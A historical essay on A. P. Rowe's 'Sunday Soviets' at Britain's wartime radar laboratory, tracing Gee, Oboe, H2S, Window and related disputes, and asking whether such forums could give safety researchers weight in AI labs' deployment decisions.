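# The Sunday Soviets at Britain's wartime radar laboratory as a model for safety forums inside AI labs

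## What were the Sunday Soviets, and why compare an AI lab with them?

The Sunday Soviets were informal meetings at the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), the main British centre for air force radar research in the Second World War. A. P. Rowe, the physicist who ran TRE, held them from 1940 until the war ended. On Sundays, scientists of every rank met air marshals, officials and sometimes ministers to debate what equipment the air force needed and what the laboratory could build. The name, from the Russian word for a council, was a joke about equality of rank, since a young civilian could contradict an air marshal at these meetings.

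Companies that build advanced AI models have a similar problem. Some of their staff study how a new model could cause harm, and other people decide whether to release it. A regular meeting like Rowe's might bring the two groups together. To judge whether it would, we first have to examine the history, because the written record of the Soviets is weaker than their reputation.

### Radar and the man who ran it

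Radar detects distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance. British work on it began with a test near Daventry, in the English Midlands, on 26 February 1935. The radio researchers Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver, and a borrowed bomber flew through the signal of a BBC transmitter. They followed the plane for several miles from the changes in signal strength (Royal Society, 2019). Their later work on the Suffolk coast, at Orfordness and then Bawdsey, led to Chain Home, a line of early warning stations running from Scotland to Cornwall. In 1940 those stations gave Fighter Command enough notice of German raids to send up fighters to intercept them.

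Rowe was involved in this work before there was any radar. He had studied physics in London and worked in a science unit of the Air Ministry. Purbeck Radar's *Jimmy Rowe*, a short biography by Bill and Jonathan Penley, describes how in 1934 he arranged a demonstration of the concrete "sound mirrors" on Romney Marsh, which were meant to pick up the noise of approaching aircraft. Before the visiting air marshal arrived, a horse-drawn milk float went by and drowned everything out. Rowe then read all the ministry's files on air defence, which was not part of his junior job, and wrote to his chief, Harry Wimperis, that Britain would lose a major war unless somebody found a new approach. Wimperis took the warning to the minister, which led to a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, with Rowe as its secretary. Watson-Watt suggested to this committee that aircraft could be detected by radio,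 and Rowe watched the Daventry test on its behalf. In May 1938, when Watson-Watt left for London, Rowe took over the research station at Bawdsey.

The laboratory then moved three times. According to Penley's *TRE History*, the main air force team went to Dundee just before the declaration of war, and about 200 people moved on to Worth Matravers, a village on the Dorset coast near Swanage, in May 1940. The name TRE dates from that November, according to the University of Manchester's *Telecommunications Research Establishment (T.R.E)*. In May 1942, amid growing worry about German attacks on the coast, the staff moved again and took over Malvern College, a boys' boarding school in Worcestershire. They numbered about 2,000 by then, and according to the Malvern Museum, the town had to house them and their families almost overnight. At the end of the war there were about 3,500 staff, plus many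 service personnel.

Rowe kept a steel board on his office wall with a magnetic nameplate for each member of staff. Penley notes that the junior names came off it as the staff grew. Opening a meeting to every rank means something different in a laboratory of 3,500 people than in one of 200.

### Who could put a radar set into service

TRE could invent equipment and build the first few sets, but it could not order anything into service. From 1940 it belonged to the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which ran the research establishments and placed contracts with manufacturers. The Air Staff, the senior officers who planned the air war, decided what the air force required. Fighter, Bomber and Coastal Commands flew the aircraft, so they had to fit the sets, train the crews and bear the consequences. The University of Adelaide's *Albert Percival Rowe*, a biography adapted from the *Australian Dictionary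 of Biography*, also lists the Treasury and the manpower authorities among the bodies TRE had to work with, all in secret.

J. R. Whitehead, who designed equipment at TRE for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, gives an example of the ordinary channels in *Memoirs of a Boffin* ("boffin" was wartime slang for a scientist). After an urgent request for about 125 radio beacons to guide aircraft back to their bases, he had a tested prototype within 48 hours of continuous work. The quickest way to make the rest was to take parts from a production line at the Ferranti company, but he had to telex London for authority. The production department was unhelpful at first, and he got the parts only after more telexes. All the beacons were ready 30 days after he arrived at the factory, so the delay cannot have been long. But Whitehead generally believed that officials who stood between the people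 with a problem and the people able to solve it would always make the solution too late.

Besides the problem of permission, each side lacked facts that the other had. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* (2000), a review of Louis Brown's history of wartime radar, describes the basic problem of any new weapon as connecting the person who knows what is technically possible with the person who knows what the military needs. Military caste and the scientists' ignorance of operations both get in the way. The review contrasts Britain with Pearl Harbor, where the American defenders had adequate radar but no effective plan for using it.

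Rowe's meetings followed an earlier British answer to this. Watson-Watt, in *British Radar in WW2*, dated the "revolution" to 1935, when politicians, officers and scientists came into "intimate and continuous contact". He also quoted Lord Swinton, a former air minister, as saying that the scientists had been part of the Air Staff from the start. That claim is about a few senior scientists. In 1940 Rowe set a fixed day for this contact and moved it to the laboratory, where the people who built the equipment could join in.

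### What happened on a Sunday

Rowe had the idea for the Sunday Soviets at Worth Matravers in 1940. He invited senior officers to visit on Sundays and meet the engineers and scientists, according to Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe and his 'Sunday Soviets'*, part of an oral history project on radar. Whitehead's list of visitors includes Cabinet ministers, Tizard, commanders-in-chief, generals, admirals and air marshals. The Penleys say the meetings also kept industry in touch.

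The visitors needed little persuading. Bernard Lovell, who later founded the Jodrell Bank radio observatory, was a young physicist at TRE during the war. In Web of Stories' *Being given the job of improving the bombing success rate*, an interview recorded in January 2007, he remembered that the visitors were glad to get out of London and into the country. Whitehead thought the meetings attracted them more than the seaside did, since there were plenty of resorts nearer London. The visitors could have summoned Rowe's staff to Whitehall, but they went to the laboratory instead.

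In the Swanage years the meetings took place at the Grosvenor Hotel, according to Bournemouth University, and after the move they took place at Malvern College. Whitehead writes that they were held in Rowe's office on Sunday mornings, although a picture caption in his memoir mentions the hotel. Rowe may have used both.

The commanders seem to have typically begun by describing their problems and plans, and the scientists to have answered with what they could build. Because the meetings were graded Top Secret, the commanders could speak frankly, and the scientists learned what their equipment was for, which they usually didn't know. There was little ceremony about who spoke. Lovell called it a "free for all" in which the young "could say what we liked to the air marshals", and he thought they could get the air marshals' views in return. A junior officer could hardly have done the same, but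 the civilian scientists held no military rank, and their only superior in the room had asked them to speak.

People chiefly remember the Soviets for their quick decisions. Whitehead writes that if a suggestion appealed to the senior visitors, they gave authority to proceed on the spot. Bournemouth University attributes this to the main decision-makers all being present. A proposal sent through ordinary channels had to pass from the scientist to Rowe, the ministry, the Air Staff and then a command, and it could stall at any stage. On a Sunday, the same people heard it together. They could question the person who had thought of it, and that person could answer objections before they led to a refusal.

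The paperwork came afterwards, if at all. Whitehead's extreme example is Red Queen, an operation later in the war against hit-and-run bombing raids. He says that its planners conceived, ran and finished it within the Soviets, and that no document, not even the formal authorisation, circulated until weeks after it was over.

Senior officials also made demands. In October 1941 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, attended a Sunday Soviet at TRE. By Lovell's account, he required Rowe to divert staff to the problem of getting bombers to their targets, which was closer to an order than to a free exchange of ideas. The Penleys trace three navigation and bombing systems, Gee, Oboe and H2S, directly to the meetings.

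### How equal was the room?

Rowe's own theory of management was more hierarchical than the joking name "Sunday Soviets" suggests. The Adelaide biography describes his model, which he credited with much of radar's success. The head of a research enterprise should make policy in regular, informal meetings with a small group of leaders, most of whom he has picked himself, and they should criticise one another freely. If they cannot agree, he should act alone. The leaders should then inspire and command the people below them, whom Rowe described as second- and third-rate and suited to plainer tasks. Even young people with the potential to lead should first obey and learn. When Rowe later ran the University of Adelaide, he founded a staff club and tried to keep lecturers and tutors out of it.

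The biography does not mention the Soviets by name, so it may describe other meetings at TRE. But it is hard to reconcile with Bournemouth University's statement that even the most junior staff were encouraged to contribute. One possible explanation is that the people who remember speaking up were not the most junior. Lovell was 28 when Cherwell came to TRE and had held a doctorate for five years, and within months Rowe put him in charge of a major project. Whitehead was deputy head of his group by the time of the move to Malvern. Both were young and junior compared with an air marshal, but they were rising within the laboratory. The equality that the witnesses describe may have been between talented scientists and senior officers, and most of the 2,000 staff may not have attended.

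Not all of Rowe's leading scientists felt that he listened to them, either. Edward "Taffy" Bowen, a member of the original radar team, led the early work on sets small enough to carry in aircraft. He complained that Rowe had given him too little support in 1938, and W. B. Lewis became Rowe's deputy ahead of him. E. H. Putley, a TRE scientist who became one of its historians, defended Rowe's priorities. He found Rowe a complex man whose strong sense of mission made him difficult to live with, but thought he was right to put most of the resources of 1938 and 1939 into finishing the coastal warning stations, and to keep research on airborne and shorter-wave radar alive in 1940. Britain did need those stations in the summer of 1940, which supports Putley's defence of Rowe's priorities but does not address how Rowe treated Bowen. Putley was probably judging at second hand, because the typescript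 listed in AIP's *E. H. Putley papers* covers his work at TRE from August 1942.

In another interview for Web of Stories, Lovell described a small group working on radar with a wavelength of a few centimetres, which allowed a much sharper beam from an aerial that would fit in an aircraft. In the crisis of 1940 there was heavy pressure to drop such work and concentrate on existing equipment, but Lewis persuaded Rowe to let the group continue. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, came down and "preached" to them about the existing 1.5-metre equipment, and they quietly went on with the centimetre work. Lovell does not say that this was a Sunday Soviet, but it shows that staff at TRE could let an air marshal talk and then carry on as before, instead of speaking plainly to him.

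### How good the evidence is

Most accounts of the meetings come from people who took part in them or from bodies that commemorate TRE. Whitehead's is the most detailed and the least restrained. He wrote after 1986, aggrieved that histories of radar had neglected the Swanage years. He says that the Soviets "probably had more influence on the outcome of the war" than any other single activity, military or civilian, but gives no support for that ranking. He also believed that German aircraft machine-gunned Swanage's main street on Monday mornings to catch the distinguished visitors on their way to the London train. That would mean the enemy knew the timetable of a Top Secret meeting, yet a few lines later he writes that there is no record of anyone betraying its trust.

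Lovell was 93 when he gave the 2007 interview about events 65 years earlier. His account of the free-for-all is first-hand, but much of his story about the autumn of 1941 is not, as he says himself, because he joined that project only at the end of December. He also admired Rowe, and his 1976 obituary of him in *The Times* ended by complaining that Britain had never recognised Rowe as one of the "critical agents of survival and victory". Rowe's 1948 book, *One Story of Radar*, is the convener's own version. In 1945 Rowe objected to both the facts and the presentation of a draft official history, so the participants were already disputing the story before the laboratory left Malvern College.

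Alton and Weiskittel (1977), in *Report on the correspondence and papers of Albert Percival Rowe*, catalogued what Rowe's widow gave to the Imperial War Museum and found "very little material" on his years at TRE. It includes a chart of the command structure from October 1943, songs for TRE social evenings, and a challenge to a baseball game from the American laboratory at Malvern. The catalogue lists no minutes of a Sunday Soviet, as one would expect if Whitehead is right about the paperwork.

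The sources give a fairly reliable picture of the customs of the Sunday Soviets, but not of how the meetings were run. Whitehead, Lovell and Bournemouth University agree that senior visitors came, the meetings were informal and young scientists spoke freely, and two of the three describe approval on the spot. But none of them, and neither of the Penleys, says how many people attended, who took the chair, whether there was an agenda or who kept track of what the meeting had agreed. Lovell says the meetings took place every Sunday, while the Penleys say only that they were regular. None of these sources describes an idea that the meetings rejected. That omission is the most awkward for anybody who wants to copy the Soviets, because a list of refusals would help to show whether the people there judged ideas well or merely quickly.

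### The same problem in an AI lab

An AI lab here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains large general-purpose models and offers them to customers. A deployment decision is a decision about whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Labs usually have options between full release and none, such as giving the model to a handful of outside testers, selling it to businesses before the public, disabling a risky ability or adding filters that limit what it will answer. Deployment decisions also cover internal deployment, the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems. Internal deployment often begins before any public release, so the first decision that matters for safety may come well before the launch.

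A safety researcher at an AI lab studies how models can cause harm or misbehave and how to prevent it. One might test whether a model gives useful help to somebody trying to make a weapon, while another might look for signs that it deceives its users. The product team turns the model into something customers will pay for, usually with a launch date to meet. The product team and launch staff correspond to the air force commanders and crews at TRE. They are the operational staff, the people who use or field a system. A chief executive or senior committee, rather than the researchers or the operational staff, may make the final decision. Decision rights are the settled rules about who may approve, block or overrule a decision.

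In both settings, the people with the technical knowledge are not the people with the power to field a system. The TRE physicist knew what a new radar set could detect, while the air marshal knew what his crews met over Germany and had the authority to act. The safety researcher knows how a model behaved under test, while the product team knows what customers do with the current one and what a month's delay would cost. Nobody appears to have proposed the Soviets in print as a model for AI labs, so it is an open question whether a regular meeting of researchers, operational staff and people with the power to decide could give safety findings real weight in a deployment decision. An obvious reason for doubt is that Rowe's scientists mostly sought approval from visitors who badly wanted new equipment, whereas a safety researcher may have to ask for a delay from people who may have promised the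 model to customers by the end of the month.

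## What did the meetings change?

The Penleys credit the Sunday Soviets with three bombing aids, Gee, Oboe and H2S. The idea for Gee is older than the meetings, so they cannot be credited with inventing it. Oboe cannot be traced to a particular meeting. H2S does go back to the meeting on Sunday, 26 October 1941, but by Rowe's account the participants left without finding a good answer.

All three systems dealt with the problem of navigating bombers at night. Heavy daylight losses had driven Bomber Command to fly mainly after dark, over a blacked-out country that was often under cloud. A navigator had to work out his position from his speed, his heading and an estimate of the wind, and his errors grew with every hour in the air.

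### Gee and Oboe

With Gee, a navigator could fix his position from radio pulses sent from Britain. The official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), describes a master station and two "slave" stations. On a small screen, the navigator measured the time between the arrival of the master's pulse and that of each slave's. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so he could work out from each time gap how much farther he was from one station than from the other. All the points with the same difference in distance lie on a curve called a hyperbola, so the two gaps gave him two curves, and his aircraft was where they crossed on the chart.

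Any number of crews could use Gee's pulses at once, but its stations reached only a few hundred miles. That covered the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area, but not Hamburg or Berlin. Lovell told Web of Stories that over the Ruhr a crew could place itself within an ellipse of about eight miles by four, which is accurate enough to find a city but not a factory. Gee entered service in March 1942, and after August the Germans generally jammed it over their own territory.

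The idea for Gee predates the Sunday Soviets, so it can't have come from one. According to Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe & his Sunday Soviets*, R. J. Dippy, who worked at Bawdsey, proposed the scheme to Watson-Watt in 1938, two years before Rowe started the Soviets. Dippy meant it to help aircraft find their own bases and land in bad weather, and later suggested extending the grid across northern Europe. He had authority to develop it in August 1940, and service trials began a year later. A Sunday visitor may have helped to secure that authority, or commanders may have encouraged Dippy to turn a landing aid into a bombing aid, but this is guesswork. Despite its title, the Bournemouth history doesn't mention any meeting where people discussed Gee.

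Oboe reversed the arrangement, so that operators on the ground tracked the aircraft. Black's *The introduction of OBOE and H2S into RAF Bomber Command* describes a station at Dover, known as "Cat", and another at Cromer in Norfolk, known as "Mouse". Each sent pulses to a transmitter in the bomber, which returned them, and the delay gave the distance. The Dover operator used sounds in the pilot's headphones to keep him on an arc at a constant distance from Dover. When the aircraft reached the right distance from Cromer, the operator there gave the signal to release the bombs. Black puts the system's accuracy at ten yards, but the fall of the bomb added further error, so Lovell's figure of a few hundred yards is probably the better guide to where a bomb landed.

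Oboe was accurate, but one pair of stations could control only about six aircraft an hour. Its range was about 270 miles even for an aircraft flying very high, because the signals did not follow the curve of the earth. Bomber Command therefore put Oboe into a few Mosquitoes, which were fast and could fly at 28,000 feet or more, and had them drop markers for the main force to aim at. These flights began in December 1942.

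A. H. Reeves proposed Oboe and F. E. Jones worked on it with him at TRE, as part of a planned study of bombing without sight of the target. It was already in development when Cherwell came to the Soviet in October 1941, so that meeting cannot have produced it. Oboe's later history also suggests that the Soviets did not settle arguments quickly. The people Rowe needed to persuade had a standing invitation, but several years of Sunday meetings did not persuade all of them. Officials outside TRE did not welcome Oboe, and some critics thought it suicidal to hold a steady course over the Ruhr. Cherwell disliked its short range. Black reports Rowe as writing that the system remained controversial to the end of the war, although fewer than one in 400 of the Mosquitoes that used it were lost.

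### What the Butt Report found

The demand for something better than Gee and Oboe came from a statistical inquiry. In the summer of 1941 Cherwell had doubts about Bomber Command's accuracy, and David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist, investigated on his behalf. Butt examined more than 600 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July, along with crews' reports and other records. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target. His report, dated 18 August, gave these proportions for the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked:

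| Target or conditions | Aircraft within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| No moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft that set out did not claim an attack, so the success rate was one in three among bombers that claimed one but little more than one in five among all those sent.

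Later writers have mixed these numbers up. War History Online applies one in five to the bombers that reported an attack, but that is close to the right figure for all the bombers sent out. Bournemouth University says 10 per cent of aircraft "sometimes" got within ten miles, which looks like the Ruhr figure with the distance doubled. Lovell correctly remembered one in three but thought the bombs had been scattered over 75 square miles. That is roughly the area within five miles of a target, which was Butt's definition of a hit. The definition was very generous, since a crew could bomb open fields and still count as a success.

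Bomber Command's senior officers did not accept the findings. Richard Peirse, its head, wrote that such poor bombing could not have caused the damage "known to have been achieved". Yet in October 1940 he had estimated that only one aircraft in three found its primary target on shorter flights, and one in five on longer ones. His senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, objected that the weather had been unusually bad and that the sample covered only a tenth of the flights. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later said that the best crews got them. Butt himself had admitted some weaknesses, including that crews had taken nearly half the photographs at a time other than when they released their bombs.

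Cherwell told Churchill that the figures, "however inaccurate", were striking enough to matter. By 11 September Charles Portal, the head of the air force, had agreed that night navigation was perhaps its greatest operational problem. Webster and Frankland think Butt did Bomber Command a service "second to none". The figures also led the air staff to give up, for the time being, on hitting particular railways and factories at night and to plan attacks on whole towns instead.

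None of this happened at a Sunday Soviet, as far as anyone records. The meetings relied on commanders to describe their own problems, but in 1941 the commanders were too optimistic about the most important fact of night bombing, and an outsider had to correct them with photographs. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it relied on its product teams to describe in a meeting how a model behaves with customers.

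### From the Soviet to the first raid

If Lovell was right that the Soviets took place weekly, there were nine between Butt's report and the meeting on 26 October, which discussed how to attack a target hidden by cloud. Cherwell wanted a device that worked far beyond the reach of ground stations in Britain, which ruled out Gee and Oboe. Somebody suggested following German power lines. Black, relying on Rowe, says that the meeting ended without a satisfactory proposal. Rowe had good reason to remember his own institution kindly, so his admission is stronger evidence than its admirers' praise.

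The answer came later the same week, in an ordinary discussion between two TRE teams working on centimetre radar, one led by Philip Dee and the other by a physicist named Skinner. They recalled that at Leeson House, on the hill above Swanage, their equipment had picked up echoes from the town. According to Bournemouth University, Dee was at the Soviet and remembered odd results from early night-fighter radar. Both accounts could be true if Dee heard the problem on Sunday and discussed it with his colleagues later that week.

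This led to H2S, a radar set carried on the bomber. An aerial turned inside a dome under the fuselage and swept a narrow beam over the ground. Calm water reflects little of the beam back to the aircraft, open country reflects more, and buildings reflect the most, so coastlines, rivers and towns appeared on a screen as a rough map. This worked at night, through cloud and at any distance from home. The map took skill to read and was often too blurred for bombing, and the beam gave away the aircraft's position to German defences. Typical errors over Germany were still about two miles in the winter of 1943–44.

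In November 1941 two of Dee's staff, O'Kane and Hensby, tilted the aerial of an experimental night-fighter set downwards and flew it over southern England in a Blenheim bomber. Their film of the screen showed separate echoes from Salisbury and from airfield hangars. Lovell, who had not yet joined the project, later heard that Dee rushed the film to Rowe before it was properly fixed, and that Rowe said, "This will mean the end of the war". Army camps on Salisbury Plain also gave strong echoes, so a navigator would need to know which bright spot was a town.

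At a meeting he called on 23 December, Archibald Sinclair, the minister responsible for the air force, ordered six flights to check whether the same objects produced the same echoes each time, and he started the H2S programme. H2S was the Soviets' best-known success, but it did not come from the on-the-spot approval they were famous for. The authority to proceed came from Sinclair's meeting, eight weeks after the Soviet, once there were echoes to examine.

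Rowe put Lovell in charge around the turn of the year, although Lovell did not want the job because he was busy with radar for fighters. The first Halifax, a four-engined bomber, reached Hurn airfield near Bournemouth in March 1942, and in April it detected towns only four or five miles away. This was much worse than expected from the Blenheim tests, partly because the heavy bomber flew higher and needed a different aerial. On 7 June the Halifax crashed in the Wye valley, killing eleven people, including Alan Blumlein of the electronics company EMI. Lovell and others considered his death a national disaster.

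Lovell recounts what happened next in Web of Stories' *A meeting with Winston Churchill and Robert Renwick*. On the day of the crash, Churchill had written to Sinclair that he was hearing good reports of progress. Lovell couldn't imagine where they came from, "because there was nothing good about it". On 3 July Churchill summoned Lovell and Dee to Downing Street and demanded two squadrons with H2S by October. The head of EMI said his company could not make 200 sets by then, and Churchill replied, "we don't have objections in this room". When Lovell pointed out that they had just lost the only equipment, Churchill answered that Bomber Command had lost thirty aircraft over Cologne the night before.

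This was the reverse of a Sunday Soviet, and it produced a manager with direct access to the prime minister, which the Soviets could not. Churchill put Robert Renwick, an electricity company chairman, in charge of the programme. Renwick telephoned Lovell almost every day to ask what was wrong, and if Renwick's assistant could not get a missing part, the matter went to Churchill. The date still slipped. There were 50 sets by Christmas, according to Bournemouth University, and the first operation was a raid on Hamburg on 30 January 1943. Thirteen aircraft with H2S took off, and six reached the target with their sets working.

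### What the October meeting contributed

Without that Sunday's meeting, Butt's figures would still have been on Churchill's desk, and Cherwell would still have wanted a device independent of ground stations. He could have written to Rowe to demand one. The basic observation was not new either. In the summer of 1939 the head of the airborne group at Bawdsey had flown from Suffolk to the west coast of Wales and told the pilot their route from radar echoes alone. The following winter, experimenters in Wales tried to detect towns from the air. Black adds that Watson-Watt credited the idea to Bowen, who had written to Rowe at some time between 1937 and 1940 that it might be possible to tell different ground echoes apart. If so, Rowe had received the suggestion well before he heard from Cherwell.

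There were two reasons the observation had not been put to use. The early sets used wavelengths too long to give a sharp picture, and the people who saw the echoes did not need them. Dee's group was building radar for night fighters, where echoes from the ground are a nuisance because they can hide the enemy aircraft. The officers who needed to find German towns did not know about the echoes, and Dee's group had no reason to think that anybody wanted them. On 26 October the prime minister's adviser told Dee that Bomber Command's greatest need was to see towns through cloud. Within weeks Dee's staff were flying over Salisbury with the aerial pointing down.

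Churchill gives a similar explanation on a larger scale in *"The Hinge of Fate" Use of Radar in Aerial Bombing*, a 1950 newspaper extract from his war memoirs. He wrote that several radio aids for bombers had already been proposed, but there "seemed no reason to embark on such complications" until the bombers' inaccuracy came to light. His explanation fits H2S well but is too sweeping for Gee, which was in trials the month Butt reported.

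The forum probably deserves credit for matching a known but unused finding to an urgent need within days. A letter from Cherwell might have done the same, but it would have gone to Rowe, who would have had to guess which of his groups had something relevant. Dee could make the connection himself because he was in the room. This is a smaller achievement than inventing three systems, and the evidence for it is one case that people remember because it worked. Matching findings to needs in this way would still be useful in an AI lab, where a researcher may have noticed odd behaviour in a model and set it aside, not knowing that the product team is about to give that model access to customers' email.

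The H2S case is weaker evidence of whether researchers in such a meeting could stop something, because no one had to give anything up to accept Dee's contribution.

### Germany, America and the other explanations

Germany's early use of radio navigation casts doubt on a favourite argument for the British way of working, that the Germans lacked it. Black writes that Hitler and Göring had no direct contact with their scientific advisers and that German leaders distrusted scientists throughout the war, with a "crippling effect". He may be right about the leaders, but by his own account the Luftwaffe was already using radio beams to guide bombers to British cities in 1940, well before Gee was ready. A special unit, Kampfgruppe 100, also flew ahead to mark targets, as expert British crews later did. British jamming made the beams less effective, but Germany's early lead suggests that distance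 between scientists and officers was not decisive.

The United States is a more useful comparison. Black says that the Americans at Churchill's July meeting were astonished that he dealt directly with his scientists, which their own president did not do. Yet American laboratories, after failing at first to repeat the British results, developed a three-centimetre version of H2S with a clearer picture. They worked under a different arrangement. In *White Lecture Brisbane, 1943*, White (1943) told military staff in Australia, after an official tour of Britain and America, that President Roosevelt had created a research organisation independent of the army and navy, and that the two services kept in close touch with it. Radar development therefore did not require meetings like the Sunday Soviets, though it may well have required some contact between scientists and officers.

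Britain also had advantages unrelated to the meetings. The physicists John Randall and Harry Boot at Birmingham University had developed the cavity magnetron, a device for generating powerful centimetre waves. It made a sharp radar picture of the ground possible in 1941, which it had not been in 1939. TRE could call on firms like EMI, and from July 1942 the prime minister helped remove obstacles to its work. Webster and Frankland list the new Lancaster bomber and Bomber Command's coming change of commander alongside the radar aids as grounds for hope at the end of 1941. The better results in 1943 therefore cannot all be credited to TRE, let alone to its Sunday meetings.

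White thought that close contact between the services and the laboratories was one of the main lessons from Britain. He said that the British had found no substitute for this "intimate relation", in which suggestions came from both sides. He was speaking in the middle of the war, so his view was not shaped by later legend. But he also gave a good deal of credit to operational research, meaning the groups of scientists attached to each command who studied every operation as soon as it was over. When Coastal Command's aircraft began to sight fewer submarines, one of these groups traced the decline to receivers on the U-boats, which picked up the aircraft's radar in time for the submarines to dive. The contact that White recommended was also with the "senior members" of the laboratories, a narrower group than the one Rowe is supposed to have invited.

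## Could wartime scientists also hold a system back or make it safer?

Wartime scientists sometimes persuaded commanders to restrict or change a system, though often only after many months. The Sunday Soviets seem to have played little part in this.

A proposal for a new radar set offers a commander something he wants, and trials will soon show whether the set works. He has to give something up if he follows advice to wait or to switch a set off, and even if that advice is right and saves some aircraft from crashing, nobody can tell which ones.

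Four wartime disputes show what became of such requests. They concerned a secret component of H2S, metal strips that blinded radar, radio signals that gave bombers away, and the advice of scientists at Bomber Command's own headquarters. None of the disputes is described as taking place at a Soviet. The nearest link is in the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), where an official historian called the Soviets "invaluable" for relations between TRE and the scientists attached to the air force's commands. Those scientists resisted becoming a "sales agency" for TRE's devices and sometimes argued with the laboratory about them. They measured how equipment performed on operations, so they may well have criticised it at Rowe's meetings, but the historian names no set that they stopped or delayed there.

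### The secret inside H2S

The cavity magnetron, which generated the centimetre waves for H2S, was one of Britain's most closely guarded secrets. Any set that flew over Germany would sooner or later come down there, and the magnetron was almost impossible to destroy with an explosive charge. Cherwell therefore wanted H2S to use a klystron, another device for generating such waves, whose details had already appeared in scientific journals.

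The klystron was much less powerful than the magnetron. As Black tells it, Cherwell suggested that crews could approach the target with Gee and use H2S only for the bombing. He would accept frequent failures as long as some aircraft found the target. Besides caution, he had a practical reason to prefer the klystron, because he expected the magnetron version to take longer to develop. But crews relying on Gee would again have been limited by its short range, which he wanted H2S to overcome.

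The H2S team replied that the klystron was too weak and that such poorly developed equipment would be unacceptable. Work on both versions continued for a time. Cherwell eventually gave way, and work on the klystron stopped on 15 July 1942, twelve days after Churchill set his October deadline for H2S. Black does not connect the two events, but the deadline probably did not help the case for a second version.

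Cherwell was right about the risk. On 2 February 1943, on the second raid with H2S, a night fighter near Rotterdam shot down a Stirling bomber carrying a set. Telefunken repaired the set, and when an air raid destroyed it, the Germans recovered another from a Halifax that crashed the same night. German engineers were astonished, because their superiors had postponed research on centimetre waves. With help from captured airmen, they took some months to work out fully what the set was for.

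Cherwell may have been wrong about the decision, since a klystron set might have been too weak to find a town. But he had the prime minister's confidence, which is more than most safety researchers can expect, and he still lost to engineers who knew the equipment better and were working to a deadline.

### Window

The people who wanted to delay using Window got their way for more than a year. Window was the code name for paper strips coated with aluminium paint, which bombers dropped over Germany at a rate of one packet a minute. Each strip acted as an aerial tuned to the German radars, so the operators saw a cloud of echoes and could not follow individual aircraft. Window was ready in April 1942, according to Black, but Bomber Command first used it on 24 July 1943, against Hamburg.

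The argument for waiting was that anybody could copy Window. The strips would be lying in German fields the morning after they were first used, and the radars that defended Britain were vulnerable to them too. But German gunners and fighter controllers relied on radar, and Bomber Command was losing about one aircraft in twenty on a typical raid, which was the argument for using Window. The delay left bomber crews in greater danger for the benefit of people in British cities, who might otherwise have faced German bombers that British defences could not detect. That benefit shrank as German raids on Britain dwindled.

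Freeman Dyson, later a famous physicist, started work at Bomber Command's headquarters aged 19, on the day after the first raid with Window. In *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006), he wrote that only 12 of the 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, had failed to return, and he reckoned that Window had saved about 180 men. But the Germans soon stopped trying to track individual bombers and sent their fighters into the stream of aircraft to find their own targets. Losses were close to 4 per cent on the third Hamburg raid, five days after the first, and back at 5 per cent within a month.

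These figures allow only a rough estimate of how many bombers were lost because of the delay. Window prevented about two-thirds of the expected losses on the first night. If the Germans would have needed much longer to adapt in 1942, the fifteen-month delay may have led to the loss of hundreds of bombers. If they would have adapted within a month, as they did in 1943, the delay only postponed that month of benefit and made little difference to total losses. Dyson's figures may also understate the lasting benefit. Germany was building many more night fighters in 1943, so losses might have risen above 5 per cent without Window.

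Window is a useful warning for anyone designing a safety forum, because the cautious choice of withholding it also put lives at risk. People who heard only about the dangers of release would have missed that risk.

### Signals that gave the bombers away

An enemy with the right receiver can follow a radar set's signals back to the aircraft carrying it. A glossary published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2003) lists several German receivers built for this. Naxos let a night fighter home on a bomber's H2S radar, and Korfu gave ground stations a bearing on H2S signals. Flensburg let a fighter follow Monica, a small radar in a bomber's tail that warned the crew of an aircraft behind them. The British did the same to German fighters, with one receiver that followed their radar and another that followed their identification sets, so people in Britain knew of the danger.

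The slow response is best documented for the British identification sets, known as IFF, which sent a signal to show that an aircraft was friendly. Some bomber crews used IFF over Germany because they believed that the signal also upset the radar that aimed German searchlights. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence on the air staff, called this belief a "myth" in a 1986 lecture printed by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987). He wrote reports criticising the use of IFF over Germany in 1943 and 1944. Harris resented them, and Sinclair, the minister, reprimanded Jones for one of them. Portal occasionally telephoned Harris to ask whether he had read Jones's latest report and what he was going to do about it.

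In the autumn of 1944 Jones reported that crews had switched off their identification (IFF) sets and were using H2S more sparingly. Crews gave up only a false belief by switching off IFF over Germany, yet the change took many months. Giving up H2S was harder, because a crew that never switched it on had no radar map. The sensible remedy was to restrict its use, much as an AI lab might release a model with some abilities disabled.

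Monica had a different problem, which Dyson discovered with statistics. He analysed each raid and each type of aircraft separately, because more Halifaxes than Lancasters carried Monica, and the two types had different loss rates and flew on different raids. Suppose that 100 Halifaxes went to Bremen, 60 of them with Monica, and five were lost. If Monica made no difference, about three of the five should have had it. Dyson calculated this expected number for every group, subtracted it from the actual number lost with Monica, and added up the differences. The total was slightly above zero and well within what chance could produce, so he concluded that Monica was worthless.

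His test was less suited to showing whether Monica did harm, because the crews disliked its constant false alarms and usually switched it off. A set that was off could neither warn its crew nor attract a fighter. The crews had therefore accidentally protected themselves from Flensburg before any scientist told them to switch Monica off.

### The scientists at Bomber Command

Dyson belonged to the command's Operational Research Section, whose aim was to get more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost. Richard Peirse had asked for the section in August 1941, the month of the Butt Report, and by 1944 it had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants. Its head, Basil Dickins, answered to Harris's senior staff officer and later to Harris's deputy, but he could see Harris at any time.

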